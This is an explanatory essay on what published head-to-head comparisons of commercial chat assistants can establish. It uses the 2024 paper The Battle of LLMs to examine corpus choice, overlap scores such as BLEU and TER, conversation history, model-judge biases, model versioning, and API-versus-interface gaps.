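# What head-to-head tests of commercial chat assistants on conversational question answering can establish

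## A typical comparison and the inference drawn from it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A chat assistant is the product a user talks to. It combines one or more language models with hidden instructions, tools such as web search, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters that block some requests. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Programmers can also use an application programming interface (API) to send text to the models from their own software, without the consumer product.

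Since 2023, researchers have published many studies in which they ask several commercial chat assistants the same questions, score the replies and rank the products. Companies use the rankings to choose a supplier, researchers cite them as findings about the models, and regulators may rely on them to judge whether a product is safe for a purpose such as health advice. Some of the studies test conversational question answering, where later questions depend on earlier turns. For example, if a user asks "Where did Marie Curie study?" and then "And her husband?", a system can interpret the second question only if it has kept track of the conversation.

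### The Battle of LLMs

*The Battle of LLMs*, published by Rangapur and Rangapur in May 2024, compares five large language models (LLMs): ChatGPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini, Mixtral and Claude. GPT-4 is made by OpenAI and Mixtral by the French company Mistral AI. "ChatGPT-3" is the study's own label for an earlier version of ChatGPT.

The questions came from four corpora, which are fixed, shared collections of questions with reference answers (the answers stored as correct). CoQA has more than 127,000 questions and answers from conversations about short passages of text. DialFact contains claims from dialogue, which a system has to fact-check. FaVIQ also contains claims to verify, derived from questions that people ask when looking for information. CODAH tests common sense with questions written to be hard for language models. Rangapur and Rangapur report 1,893 responses for CoQA, 5,632 for DialFact,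 183 for FaVIQ and 3,445 for CODAH. These counts are for ChatGPT and do not show how many questions each of the other four systems answered.

A program then compared every reply with its reference answer and calculated eight scores. Most measure how much text the reply and the reference answer share, and several come from research on machine translation. The table gives the results for the two OpenAI systems on CoQA.

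| Score | What it compares | ChatGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short word sequences in the reply that also occur in the reference answer | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words in common | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest run of words in the same order, gaps allowed | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | Matching words, with a penalty for scattered matches | 0.214 | 0.403 |
| TER | Edits needed to turn the reply into the reference answer, relative to length (lower is better) | 12.47 | 10.23 |
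| Jaccard | Shared words as a fraction of all distinct words | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| BARTScore | Probability that a small language model gives one text when it has the other (closer to zero is better) | -4.061 | -3.90 |
| NIST | Like BLEU, with more weight on rare sequences | 0.006 | 0.008 |

GPT-4 does better than ChatGPT-3 on all eight lines. Rangapur and Rangapur rank GPT-4 highest and write that Claude matches its performance. They think the wrong answers point to areas where the models are prone to error, and they suggest outside knowledge sources and further training for conversational tasks as remedies.

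### Versions, dates and error bars

The study's appendix on reproducibility specifies a maximum query length of 512 and an NVIDIA RTX 3070 graphics card, although four of the five systems run on their makers' own servers, so the evaluators' hardware doesn't affect their answers. The study does not give the exact version of each system, the dates of the runs, or error bars to show how much each score might have varied by chance.

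The version matters because "Claude" and "GPT-4" are names for families of models. To refer to one member, a developer needs a snapshot, which is a model version that the provider gives a fixed identifier, often a date, and says will not change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a recent model, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a newer version. Google moves the alias gemini-flash-latest to a new model with every release of that type. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed the model behind its alias chat-latest on 7 October and 24 November 2026.

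Model aliases and snapshots are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The identifier claude-sonnet-4-6 also has no date, but it is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers starting with that generation.

Versions within one model family can differ enough to change the result of a comparison. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a public leaderboard from 22 December 2023 that rated models by human users' votes. Three versions of GPT-4 had ratings of 1243, 1192 and 1158, and the main versions of Claude had 1149, 1131 and 1117, with the oldest rated highest. The smallest gap between a GPT-4 version and one of these Claude versions was 9 points, which means that voters would prefer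 the higher-rated model about 51% of the time. The largest gap, 126 points, means they would prefer it about 67% of the time. Judged only by these voters' preferences, the claim that Claude matches GPT-4 was therefore nearly true for one pair of versions and clearly false for another.

The two OpenAI columns in *The Battle of LLMs* most likely date from April 2023 or before, at least eight months before Mistral released Mixtral. If so, the table compares systems from different periods as if they were contemporaries. Rangapur and Wang (2023), in *ChatGPT-Crawler*, tested ChatGPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same four corpora in April 2023. Their 64 automatic scores (eight for each system on each corpus) reappear in *The Battle of LLMs* to the last digit, even though the reported number of responses had grown from 991 to 1,893 on CoQA and from 58 to 183 on FaVIQ. New averages over so many more responses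 would almost certainly have differed somewhere. The 2024 paper also omits the 2023 paper's human ratings of whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer.

Error bars matter partly because a model can give different answers to the same question. A language model produces a reply one word (or fragment) at a time, usually by drawing each one at random according to its probability. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives candidate word *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of that word is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). When two words' raw scores differ by 1, the likelier word is about 2.7 times as probable as the other at *T* = 1, about 7.4 times at *T* = 0.5, and about 1.6 times at *T* = 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top word almost every time.

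Rangapur and Wang noticed the effect of such variation themselves, finding that ChatGPT-3 sometimes gave inconsistent answers to the same question about the same passage. An evaluator who knows the temperature can at least repeat the test under the same conditions, but this has become harder because some recent models no longer let users set it. OpenAI does not accept custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, reports the same of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The practical way to learn how much these models' answers vary is to ask each question several times.

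### Mixtral as the exception

Mixtral is the only open-weight model among the five systems, which means that anyone can download and keep its weights (the numbers set during training, also called parameters). Jiang and colleagues describe a model with 47 billion parameters, divided in each layer into eight groups called experts. For every word or word fragment, a small routing network selects two of the eight, so the model uses only about 13 billion parameters at a time. Mistral released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits academic and commercial use.

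If a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can still check a result after the product is withdrawn. Mistral's documentation pages, *Mixtral 8x7B* and *Mixtral 8x22B*, show that the company retired both Mixtral models from its own service on 30 March 2025, but the pages still link to the weights. A researcher with suitable hardware can therefore put the questions of 2024 to the same Mixtral today. Nobody outside the company can do that with a closed model once its provider has withdrawn it.

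To do so, however, the researcher would have to know which Mixtral model to load, and *The Battle of LLMs* does not specify it. By Mistral's figures, the smaller one needs about 94 gigabytes of graphics memory at its usual precision, but Rangapur and Rangapur report that their card had 16. They may have used a compressed copy, which can answer differently from the original, or a hosted service.

Outsiders can also learn little about a model's training data from its open weights. Jiang and colleagues say only that the data was multilingual and that they used a larger share of non-English text than for an earlier model. It is as unclear for Mixtral as for GPT-4 whether the training data included CoQA or the other three corpora.

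### How common these gaps are

The study is a useful example because it is typical and because it reports enough for others to examine, including the corpora, the response counts and a full table of scores. Many comparisons report less. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies that tested chat assistants on medical questions, found through a literature search in October 2023. Only one study fully described the version of the model it tested. None fully reported the model's settings, including temperature, and 36 described no characteristics of the model. In 121 studies, the researchers did not explain why they chose the systems they tested.

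Reporting has improved since then, at least in medicine. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* covers eight assistants, which an investigator in Lanzhou queried through their official websites between 1 and 10 February 2026, using the same wording each time. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots* gives a query date, a place and a displayed model name for assistants tested in June 2026. It lists the model for Microsoft's Copilot as "Not publicly disclosed", so even careful evaluators can be unable to find out which model they tested. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of questions about vitamin D deficiency in children, warns that the same chatbot name may refer to different models over time.

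*Critical Insights into Leading Conversational AI Models* (2025) repeats an older ranking in which GPT-4 came first with 84.1% accuracy and Claude last with 64.5%, whereas Rangapur and Rangapur found the two level. A reader who has only the models' names cannot tell whether the two findings contradict each other or concern different models and tasks.

The systems in *The Battle of LLMs* are now generations old. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model's general release on 10 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a cheaper model eight days later. Mistral directs former Mixtral users to Mistral Small 4. The 2024 scores can't guide a choice among these newer models, but the way people reason from scores to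 a choice has changed much less than the models have.

### From a higher score to a better assistant

Rangapur and Rangapur observed that some systems' replies were closer to the reference answers than others', by eight measures on four corpora. A buyer infers from the ranking that GPT-4 and Claude are better than their rivals at answering questions in conversation. This inference depends on seven premises.

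1. The test measures conversational answering. The questions have to depend on earlier turns, and the scoring has to reward correct replies however they are worded. There is reason for doubt here, since some of the study's own scores do not fit together arithmetically.
2. The names pick out definite systems. "Claude is better than Gemini" has a clear meaning only if there is one Claude and one Gemini that the sentence is about.
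3. Those systems persist. A buyer wants to know about the product that will answer next month, which has to be the one that the researchers tested or to behave like it.
4. No system had an advantage from answers it had already seen. All four corpora were public by the end of 2021, so a developer may have collected the questions and reference answers along with other text from the internet.
5. The gap exceeds chance. Another sample of questions, or a second run on the same ones, should leave the leader in front. The fewer the questions the harder this is to show, and FaVIQ contributed 183 responses.
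6. The gaps form an order. If one system leads on some corpora or scores and trails on others, the overall ranking reflects someone's decision about which results count most. GPT-4 leads ChatGPT-3 throughout the table above, for example, but falls slightly behind it on DialFact by BARTScore.
7. The errors show what the systems lack. This premise supports the advice about remedies, for which Rangapur and Rangapur also offer a few sample conversations. A wrong answer can come from missing knowledge, but also from an ambiguous question, a faulty reference answer or an unlucky draw.

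Some of these premises can fail without undermining the others. If the systems have changed since the test, the ranking may still have been correct at the time. If the errors don't show what caused them, one assistant may still be better than another, and only the advice on how to improve them is unsupported. A mismatch between the test and conversation is more serious, because then even a large and stable gap doesn't measure what the buyer wanted to know.

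A bigger test does not make up for the other weaknesses either. More questions reduce the influence of chance, but they do not help if one system has memorised the corpus. That system will keep its lead on further questions from the same source, and the larger sample will make its unearned advantage look more certain.

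## What the corpora and the scores measure

Only one of the four corpora in *The Battle of LLMs*, CoQA, consists of connected questions. It accounts for 1,893 of the 11,153 ChatGPT responses Rangapur and Rangapur report, or 17%. About half of the responses are to DialFact, a corpus of single claims placed in dialogues, and the remaining third are to FaVIQ and CODAH, which contain no dialogue. Most of the evidence for the ranking therefore comes from tasks other than answering questions in conversation.

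### How much conversation each corpus contains

Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) built the CoQA corpus by pairing crowd workers to talk about a short passage that both could see. One worker asked questions, and the other highlighted the evidence in the passage and edited it into a natural answer. The conversations average 15 questions, and the answers average 2.7 words. In one conversation, about a woman's eightieth birthday, the questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors, then asks "How many?" and "Who?".

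Reddy and colleagues examined 150 questions and found that about 30% made sense on their own. Another 50% contained a word such as "he" or "it" that referred back to something earlier, and 20% depended on the conversation but contained no such word. They also gave people 300 questions of one or two words, with varying amounts of the earlier conversation. People scored 19.9 with no earlier turns, 79.8 with one and 86.4 with all of them, where 100 is a perfect match with the reference answers.

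A system can still do fairly well on CoQA overall while ignoring the conversation. One system that Reddy and colleagues built scored 62.7 when given no earlier turns and 67.2 when given two, so most of its score came from the passage and the current question. That system dates from 2018, and a modern assistant may make better use of the history. But if one assistant keeps track of a conversation and another doesn't, their CoQA scores could differ only slightly.

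QuAC, which Rangapur and Rangapur did not use, is closer to the way people look for information. In *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) had a "student" ask about a section of a Wikipedia article after seeing only the section's heading and the article's opening paragraph. A "teacher" who could see the section answered with excerpts from it. Because the students did not know what the section contained, they asked more open questions, and 20% of their questions had no answer in the text. The answers are also longer than CoQA's, at about 15 words and punctuation marks. Of 100 questions that Choi and colleagues examined, 86 needed some context to interpret, though often that context was just the article's subject, not an earlier turn.

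*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds 22,245 claims, as possible next lines, to existing dialogues in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers wrote about half of the claims, and software produced the rest, for example by negating a sentence, swapping one name for another, or having a language model fill in missing words. For each claim, a system has to decide whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or does not contain enough information. In one example, a speaker mentions having family in Ireland, and the claim is "Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?", which Wikipedia refutes.

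A system needs the dialogue to know that "it" means Ireland, and *BiCon-Gate* (2026) reports that 44.3% of DialFact's test claims contain a pronoun. So DialFact tests whether a system can interpret a remark in context. But the system makes only one judgement about somebody else's conversation, and never has to answer a follow-up question or deal with the consequences of its own earlier reply.

Park, Min and colleagues (2021), in *FaVIQ*, derived 188,000 claims from questions that people had typed into Google. Some of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a film might have been shot in 2000 and released in 2001, so either year could answer the question of when it was made. Matching each year with its own event gives true claims, and swapping the years gives false ones that a real person might believe. Most of the claims come from unambiguous questions, which Park and colleagues paired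 with either the right answer or a wrong answer from a question-answering system. A language model then turned each pair into a claim. The system being tested only has to classify each claim as supported or refuted by Wikipedia.

*CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) presents 2,801 multiple-choice questions about common sense, written mostly by computer science students, who earned extra credit when their questions fooled a language model of the time. Each question describes a situation and offers four ways to continue. In one, a man on a first date wants to break the ice. The sensible continuation is that he "made a corny joke", and another option is that he "threw the ice at the wall". People chose correctly 95.3% of the time.

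In their appendix, Rangapur and Rangapur describe CODAH as a collection of social media texts for recognising humour. They also place FaVIQ in "conversational settings" and write that DialFact's conversations came from the internet. Their 3,445 responses on CODAH exceed the number of questions in the published corpus by 644. Their software may have paraphrased and modified existing questions as well as sampling them, which would explain the difference. If so, some of the questions the systems answered were not in the original corpora, and a modified question may no longer fit the stored answer.

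### How overlap scores treat a correct reply

A separate problem is that a correct reply to a good question can get a low score. One of the CoQA stories that Rangapur and Rangapur reprint is about a white kitten called Cotton. If the question is what colour Cotton was and the reference answer is "white", an assistant that replies "Cotton was white" is correct but can still score low because of the extra words.

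The standard score for CoQA is word-overlap F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference answer, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference answer is one word and the reply is a correct three-word sentence containing it, *P* is 1/3 and *R* is 1, so the two extra words reduce F1 from 1 to 0.5.

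Translation edit rate (TER) penalises the same reply more heavily. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as the smallest number of edits that turns a text into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference, so a perfect match scores 0. An edit can insert, delete or replace a word, or move a group of words. "Cotton was white" needs two deletions to match the one-word reference, so its TER is 2.

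The table compares this reply with some others. For F1, it follows CoQA's rule of ignoring "a", "an" and "the". It also leaves out punctuation and capital letters, which TER would count as further differences.

| Reply (reference answer: "white") | Correct? | F1 | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | Yes | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cotton was white | Yes | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cotton was a white kitten | Yes | 0.4 | 4 |
| Cotton was not white | No | 0.4 | 3 |
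| black | No | 0 | 1 |

TER scores the wrong answer "black" better than the correct answer "Cotton was white". F1 ranks those two answers correctly, but it gives the wrong answer "Cotton was not white" the same score as the correct answer "Cotton was a white kitten".

BLEU has a further difficulty with short answers. In its usual form, it calculates the shares of the reply's single words, two-word sequences, three-word sequences and four-word sequences that occur in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and reduces the result if the reply is shorter than the reference. "Cotton was white" has no two-word sequence in common with "white", so the product is zero. Evaluators can avoid zeros by adding a small amount to each share or by pooling the counts over a whole corpus. But reference answers that average 2.7 words contain few longer sequences for a reply to match.

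These calculations help to explain the TER values on CoQA, which range from 10.23 for GPT-4 to 12.47 for ChatGPT-3. Values for translation are normally much lower (the two systems that Snover and colleagues tested averaged about 0.5), but an assistant that answers in full sentences can easily reach 12. If the reference answer is one word and the reply contains it, a 13-word reply has a TER of 12. If the reference answer has CoQA's average length of 2.7 words, the reply has about 35 words (12 × 2.7 to delete, plus the 2.7 that match).

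The TER values more likely reflect long replies scored against short reference answers than percentages, although researchers often report TER as a percentage. A TER of 12% would mean that most replies were nearly identical to the reference answers, and the other overlap scores would then be close to 1, but ChatGPT-3's ROUGE-1 on CoQA is 0.11.

If that is right, GPT-4 may have scored better than ChatGPT-3 on TER only because its replies were shorter. By the same arithmetic, a difference of two to six words per reply would produce the whole gap, even if both systems were right equally often. Rangapur and Rangapur do not report reply lengths, so a reader can't separate brevity from correctness.

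Reply length does not explain some other problems with the scores. Rangapur and Rangapur write that the models had an average BLEU of 0.79 and an average ROUGE-L of 0.53. But the 20 BLEU scores in their table average about 0.035, with none above 0.09, and no ROUGE-L score is above 0.31. All five systems also have a higher ROUGE-L than ROUGE-1 on CoQA. This should be impossible if both scores come from the same replies and the same formula, because ROUGE-L counts only shared words that occur in the same order. At least some of the numbers must therefore be wrong or come from different calculations.

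Overlap is an even stranger choice for the other three corpora, where each item has a small set of permitted answers. An evaluator can count how often a system picks the right label on DialFact and FaVIQ, and the right ending on CODAH. If the stored answer is "refuted" and an assistant replies "No, that's false", the two texts share no words. Rangapur and Rangapur chart the models' accuracy but do not explain how they decided whether a reply was correct.

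### Why the scores worked better for older systems

Reddy and colleagues had good reasons for using F1 on CoQA. They asked answer writers to stay close to the passage's wording, and they collected three additional answers to each test question to allow for variation. The systems they tested were trained on CoQA's training questions, so they answered in the same short style. Under those conditions, people scored 88.8 against one another's answers and the best system scored 65.4. Even then, some correct answers had no words in common. For example, "yes" and "she loved it" were both acceptable answers to whether a girl called Jenny liked her new room.

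Chat assistants have learned to be helpful to their users, who usually prefer a sentence to a single word. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo and Dziri (2023) checked by hand how well automatic scoring worked on a sample of search questions. In more than half of the cases where word matching failed, the reply meant the same as a reference answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that word matching often rejects correct answers but seldom accepts wrong ones. For example, it can reject "September 8, 2010" when the reference answer is "8 September 2010".

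An evaluator who wants only a ranking might accept such errors if they affected every system equally. Kamalloo and Dziri provide some support for this. They found that a more flexible method, which searches the reply for a pattern that matches the reference answer, ranked the systems in the same order as human judges did, although it was still too strict. The number of other words in the reply does not affect this kind of search.

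F1, BLEU and TER are sensitive to answer length, so their errors are unequal whenever one assistant gives longer answers than another. A large test does not remove this problem. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, a 2026 comparison of four open models, used 11,515 questions from Reddit and found that all four had BLEU scores below 1% when it counted sequences of up to four words. The differences between the models were statistically significant, and the models ranked in the same order on every overlap score. But these scores measure how closely each model's wording resembled a summary of other people's answers, and models can differ reliably in wording without differing in accuracy.

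Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking every assistant for the shortest possible answer or by showing it a few examples in the corpus's style. Rangapur and Rangapur tried giving the models three examples, but they do not say whether the scores in their main table come from those runs. Asking for brief answers also changes what the test measures, because an assistant gets no credit for explaining things well.

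### Correct answers in the conversation history

Even with perfect scoring, a test of conversation has to settle what the assistant sees as the earlier part of the conversation. In most tests it sees the gold history, in which the earlier answers come from the corpus instead of the assistant. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, uses gold history for QuAC. It picks a question at random from each conversation and supplies at least two earlier questions with the correct answers. The test therefore doesn't show how an assistant's own mistakes on those earlier questions would affect its later answers.

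Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, investigated whether this affects rankings by testing four systems on 100 passages from QuAC. One was a fairly simple system based on the language model BERT. The others, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD, had extra components for relating a question to earlier turns. For each system and passage, three crowd workers held separate conversations. Each worker asked eight to twelve questions without seeing the passage, then read it and marked the answers.

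Li and colleagues noticed that these workers were not very careful judges. When a system replied that it could not answer, the workers tended to mark it wrong without checking whether the passage contained an answer. They also tended to accept any date in reply to a question about when something happened. The researchers therefore had two more people check each conversation and used the majority verdict of the three. They collected 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions and answers.

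| Method | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| System's own answers as history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own answers, with questions rewritten to fit (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Human judges in live conversation (accuracy, %) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Human judges, answerable questions only (accuracy, %) | 75.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 |

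GraphFlow scores higher than BERT with gold history but lower in live conversation. ExCorD leads HAM by 2.3 points with gold history, but the two are almost level according to the human judges. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since F1 gives partial credit for shared words and accuracy is the share of answers that the judges accepted. But a buyer who relied on the gold-history scores would have chosen GraphFlow over BERT, and would have expected an advantage for ExCorD over HAM that the judges barely found.

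A test can instead use each system's own answers as the history, but the prepared questions may then no longer make sense. One QuAC conversation begins with a question about a band's first song and continues with "How did it fare?" If the system replies that it cannot answer the first question, "it" has nothing to refer to. Li and colleagues examined 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the questions became invalid. Of the invalid questions, 44% contained a word or phrase that referred to something no longer in the conversation, 39% did not fit the flow of the conversation, and for 17% the correct answer had changed.

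Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically. Their software compared what each pronoun or description referred to under the two histories, and substituted a name where the results differed. Both this method and using the systems' own answers without any repair ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges did. The gaps between the systems' scores were still wrong, with ExCorD more than four points ahead of HAM. The researchers also checked, for each passage and each pair of systems, whether the automatic score and the human judges ranked the same system higher. No automatic method agreed with the judges on more than 70% of passages, where chance would give about 50%.

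These four systems are much weaker than current assistants and could only copy excerpts from the passage. A system that makes fewer mistakes has a history closer to the gold one, so this source of error should be smaller for current assistants. It remains, though, because even a correct answer can make a later prepared question no longer fit the conversation. In 37% of the cases where a reference no longer made sense, the system had given a correct answer to an open question that differed from the one in the corpus. Rangapur and Rangapur do not specify whether the assistants saw reference answers, their own earlier replies or no history when they answered the CoQA questions.

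### Language models as judges

Human judges recognise a correct answer in almost any wording, but hiring three people to check every conversation is slow and expensive. Many evaluators now use a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers. It can treat "Cotton was white" and "white" as the same answer, so it solves the most obvious problem with overlap scores.

Model judges have biases of their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews documented biases, including that judges can favour a reply because of its position, length or emotional tone, or because they wrote it. Newer judges still have some of these biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested recent models that handle images as well as text and found that many changed their verdict when the two replies swapped places. The models were even more easily swayed by extra words that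 added no meaning.

The biases differ from judge to judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked replies down for padding, yet preferred a complete answer to one cut short. An evaluator can therefore change the result of a close comparison by choosing a different judge. Swapping the order of the replies and averaging the two verdicts corrects for position bias, but not for a preference for length.

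Self-preference is a particular problem in comparisons of commercial assistants, because the strongest available judges usually come from the same companies as the assistants being compared. It is also hard to measure, since a model may rate its own text highly because the text really is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. To tell bias from better quality, an evaluator needs an independent standard, such as human marks for the same replies, to check whether the judge rates its own replies more generously than people do. *Judging the Judges* compared replies from Gemini and Claude and found that judges did not always favour the model from their own family.

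These biases matter most when the judge has to decide which of two replies is better overall. For a CoQA question, the judge only has to decide whether the reply agrees with the reference answer, which leaves less room for taste, though it can still make mistakes. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was a useful addition to word matching but was less accurate than people, and that its verdicts were sensitive to the instructions and to extra material in the replies. Kamalloo and Dziri found that the automatic judges of that time were poor at detecting invented facts in long answers. Today's models are far more capable, but an evaluator can easily check a judge by marking a few hundred replies by hand.

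Using an overlap score and a model judge together also helps, because overlap scores penalise long replies and most judges reward them. If an assistant with long replies wins on both, length is unlikely to be why it won on overlap. If it wins only with the judge, the evaluator has to read some of the replies to find out why.

### From prepared questions to a live conversation

CoQA and QuAC test whether a system can interpret a question with the help of earlier turns. Real users also leave things out, change their minds and correct misunderstandings. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) gave 15 models either all the instructions at once or the same information bit by bit from a simulated user. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower in the multi-turn version.

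The models had become somewhat less capable and much less consistent. According to Laban and Hayashi, a model that goes wrong early in a conversation usually fails to recover. For example, a user might ask for help planning a dinner and mention only in the third message that one guest is vegetarian. A model that has already proposed a menu may keep building on it when it should start again. A test with gold history can't detect this problem, because each question comes with an error-free history.

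Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants. They report that a method for correcting these misjudgments recovers much of the lost performance. If they are right, two products that use the same model could differ considerably in conversation, depending on how well the rest of each product infers the user's intent. Testing the model alone through an API would miss that difference.

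Evidence also suggests that training affects how well models perform in conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance. They write that without such training, even the most advanced models still perform worse in conversation than on complete requests. So two assistants with equal scores on complete questions may perform differently in conversation if only one developer has worked on this problem.

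These results don't prove that multi-turn tests would reverse a particular ranking. The order would stay the same if every assistant lost the same share of its performance, and an average loss of 39% does not show how the losses were distributed. Laban and Hayashi also used simulated users, and set tasks such as writing programs rather than answering questions about a passage. Li and colleagues studied question answering with real people, so their results are more directly relevant, but the systems they tested are older. Together, the results give a buyer reason to doubt that a ranking on a fixed corpus will hold in conversation, especially when the scores are close.

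### The case for fixed corpora

Fixed corpora remain popular partly because they save labor. Once people have written the questions and answers, a program can score thousands of replies in minutes, whereas Li and colleagues needed new conversations for every system they tested. Researchers can also reuse the same questions to compare next year's assistant with this year's, or to check another team's work. Live conversations can't be repeated exactly, and a different group of users might ask harder questions.

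The most important advantage of a fixed corpus is that every system gets the same questions. In the live test by Li and colleagues, 34.6% of the questions that people asked BERT had no answer in the passage, compared with 20.6% of those they asked GraphFlow. GraphFlow seldom declined to answer, and its replies, right or wrong, gave people something to ask about next. BERT recognised 95.2% of its unanswerable questions and GraphFlow 72.5%, so BERT benefited from getting more of them. On answerable questions, GraphFlow was clearly better.

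If both systems had received the same mix of questions, with a share *p* unanswerable, and had kept the same accuracy on each type, BERT's overall accuracy would have been 75.9(1 − *p*) + 95.2*p* and GraphFlow's 83.2(1 − *p*) + 72.5*p*. At QuAC's own share of about 20%, GraphFlow would lead by 81.0% to 79.8%. The two are equal when *p* is about 24%, and BERT leads above that. The human judges' ranking of these two systems thus depended on what people asked as well as on how well the systems answered. A company would have reason to prefer BERT if its customers often ask about things that its documents don't cover, and GraphFlow if they rarely do.

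## Which system a product name refers to

Li and colleagues could say exactly which four systems people had talked to because they ran the systems themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for ChatGPT. When a customer types in a question, OpenAI's software adds hidden instructions, selects a model, and may search the web before the model answers. An evaluator who sends the same question through the API bypasses most of these steps. The customer and the evaluator would probably both say they had asked ChatGPT, although they may have received different answers.

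### What stands between a question and an answer

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from question to answer into nine layers, from the text box to the display of the reply. The table covers the parts that matter most for comparing assistants. Reasoning effort is how much working-out a model does before it replies.

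| Component | In the consumer product | Through the API | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The provider puts them before the user's question | None by default, but developers can write their own | Whether a publicly circulated copy is complete and current |
| Choice of model | The user picks from a menu, or software picks | The developer names a model | Whether both routes lead to the same model |
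| Reasoning effort | A menu option or the provider's default | Adjustable for many models | The exact setting in the product |
| Web search and other tools | May start automatically | Off unless the developer turns them on | The rules by which the product decides to use them |
| Memory | Earlier chats and saved preferences can affect replies | The model gets only what the developer sends | Whether other traces of the user, such as browser details, have an effect |
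| Safety filters | May block or change a reply | Developers can add filters, but some of the provider's may remain | What the provider's filters changed |
| Account | Free or paid plan, and any experiment the provider is running | Developer account | Which experimental group the account is in |

A developer can therefore imitate much of a consumer product by writing similar instructions, turning on search and sending the earlier turns of the conversation. But the developer can't check the imitation against the original, because the provider doesn't reveal exactly which model produced a given reply in the product or how its servers handled the request.

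A product can also choose the model based on what the user says. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT that moves particularly sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. Researchers could not test the router at scale through the API. A single conversation can therefore include replies from more than one model, even if the user never selects a different one.

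### The same questions through both routes

Wang and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a system is reached through its web interface or its API. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, they put identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both ways. For each product, they chose the API model that seemed to match it most closely.

The study used nine benchmarks, or standard tests. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense, and the study used 858 of their 28,659 questions. It also used 200 questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 200 from AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. The ninth, AITA, measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It consists of 100 pairs of stories in which someone asks whether they were in the wrong. The second story in each pair reverses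 who was at fault, so a system that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic.

The researchers tried to make the two routes as similar as possible. They asked every question in a new chat with memory turned off, and submitted it through both routes within seconds of each other. They also turned off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they instructed Gemini not to use it. They repeated each question five times and scored all the replies the same way.

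Every system was less accurate through the interface, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The table also shows test–retest agreement, which is how often two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong.

| System | Accuracy lead of API (points) | Agreement, API (%) | Agreement, interface (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
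| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
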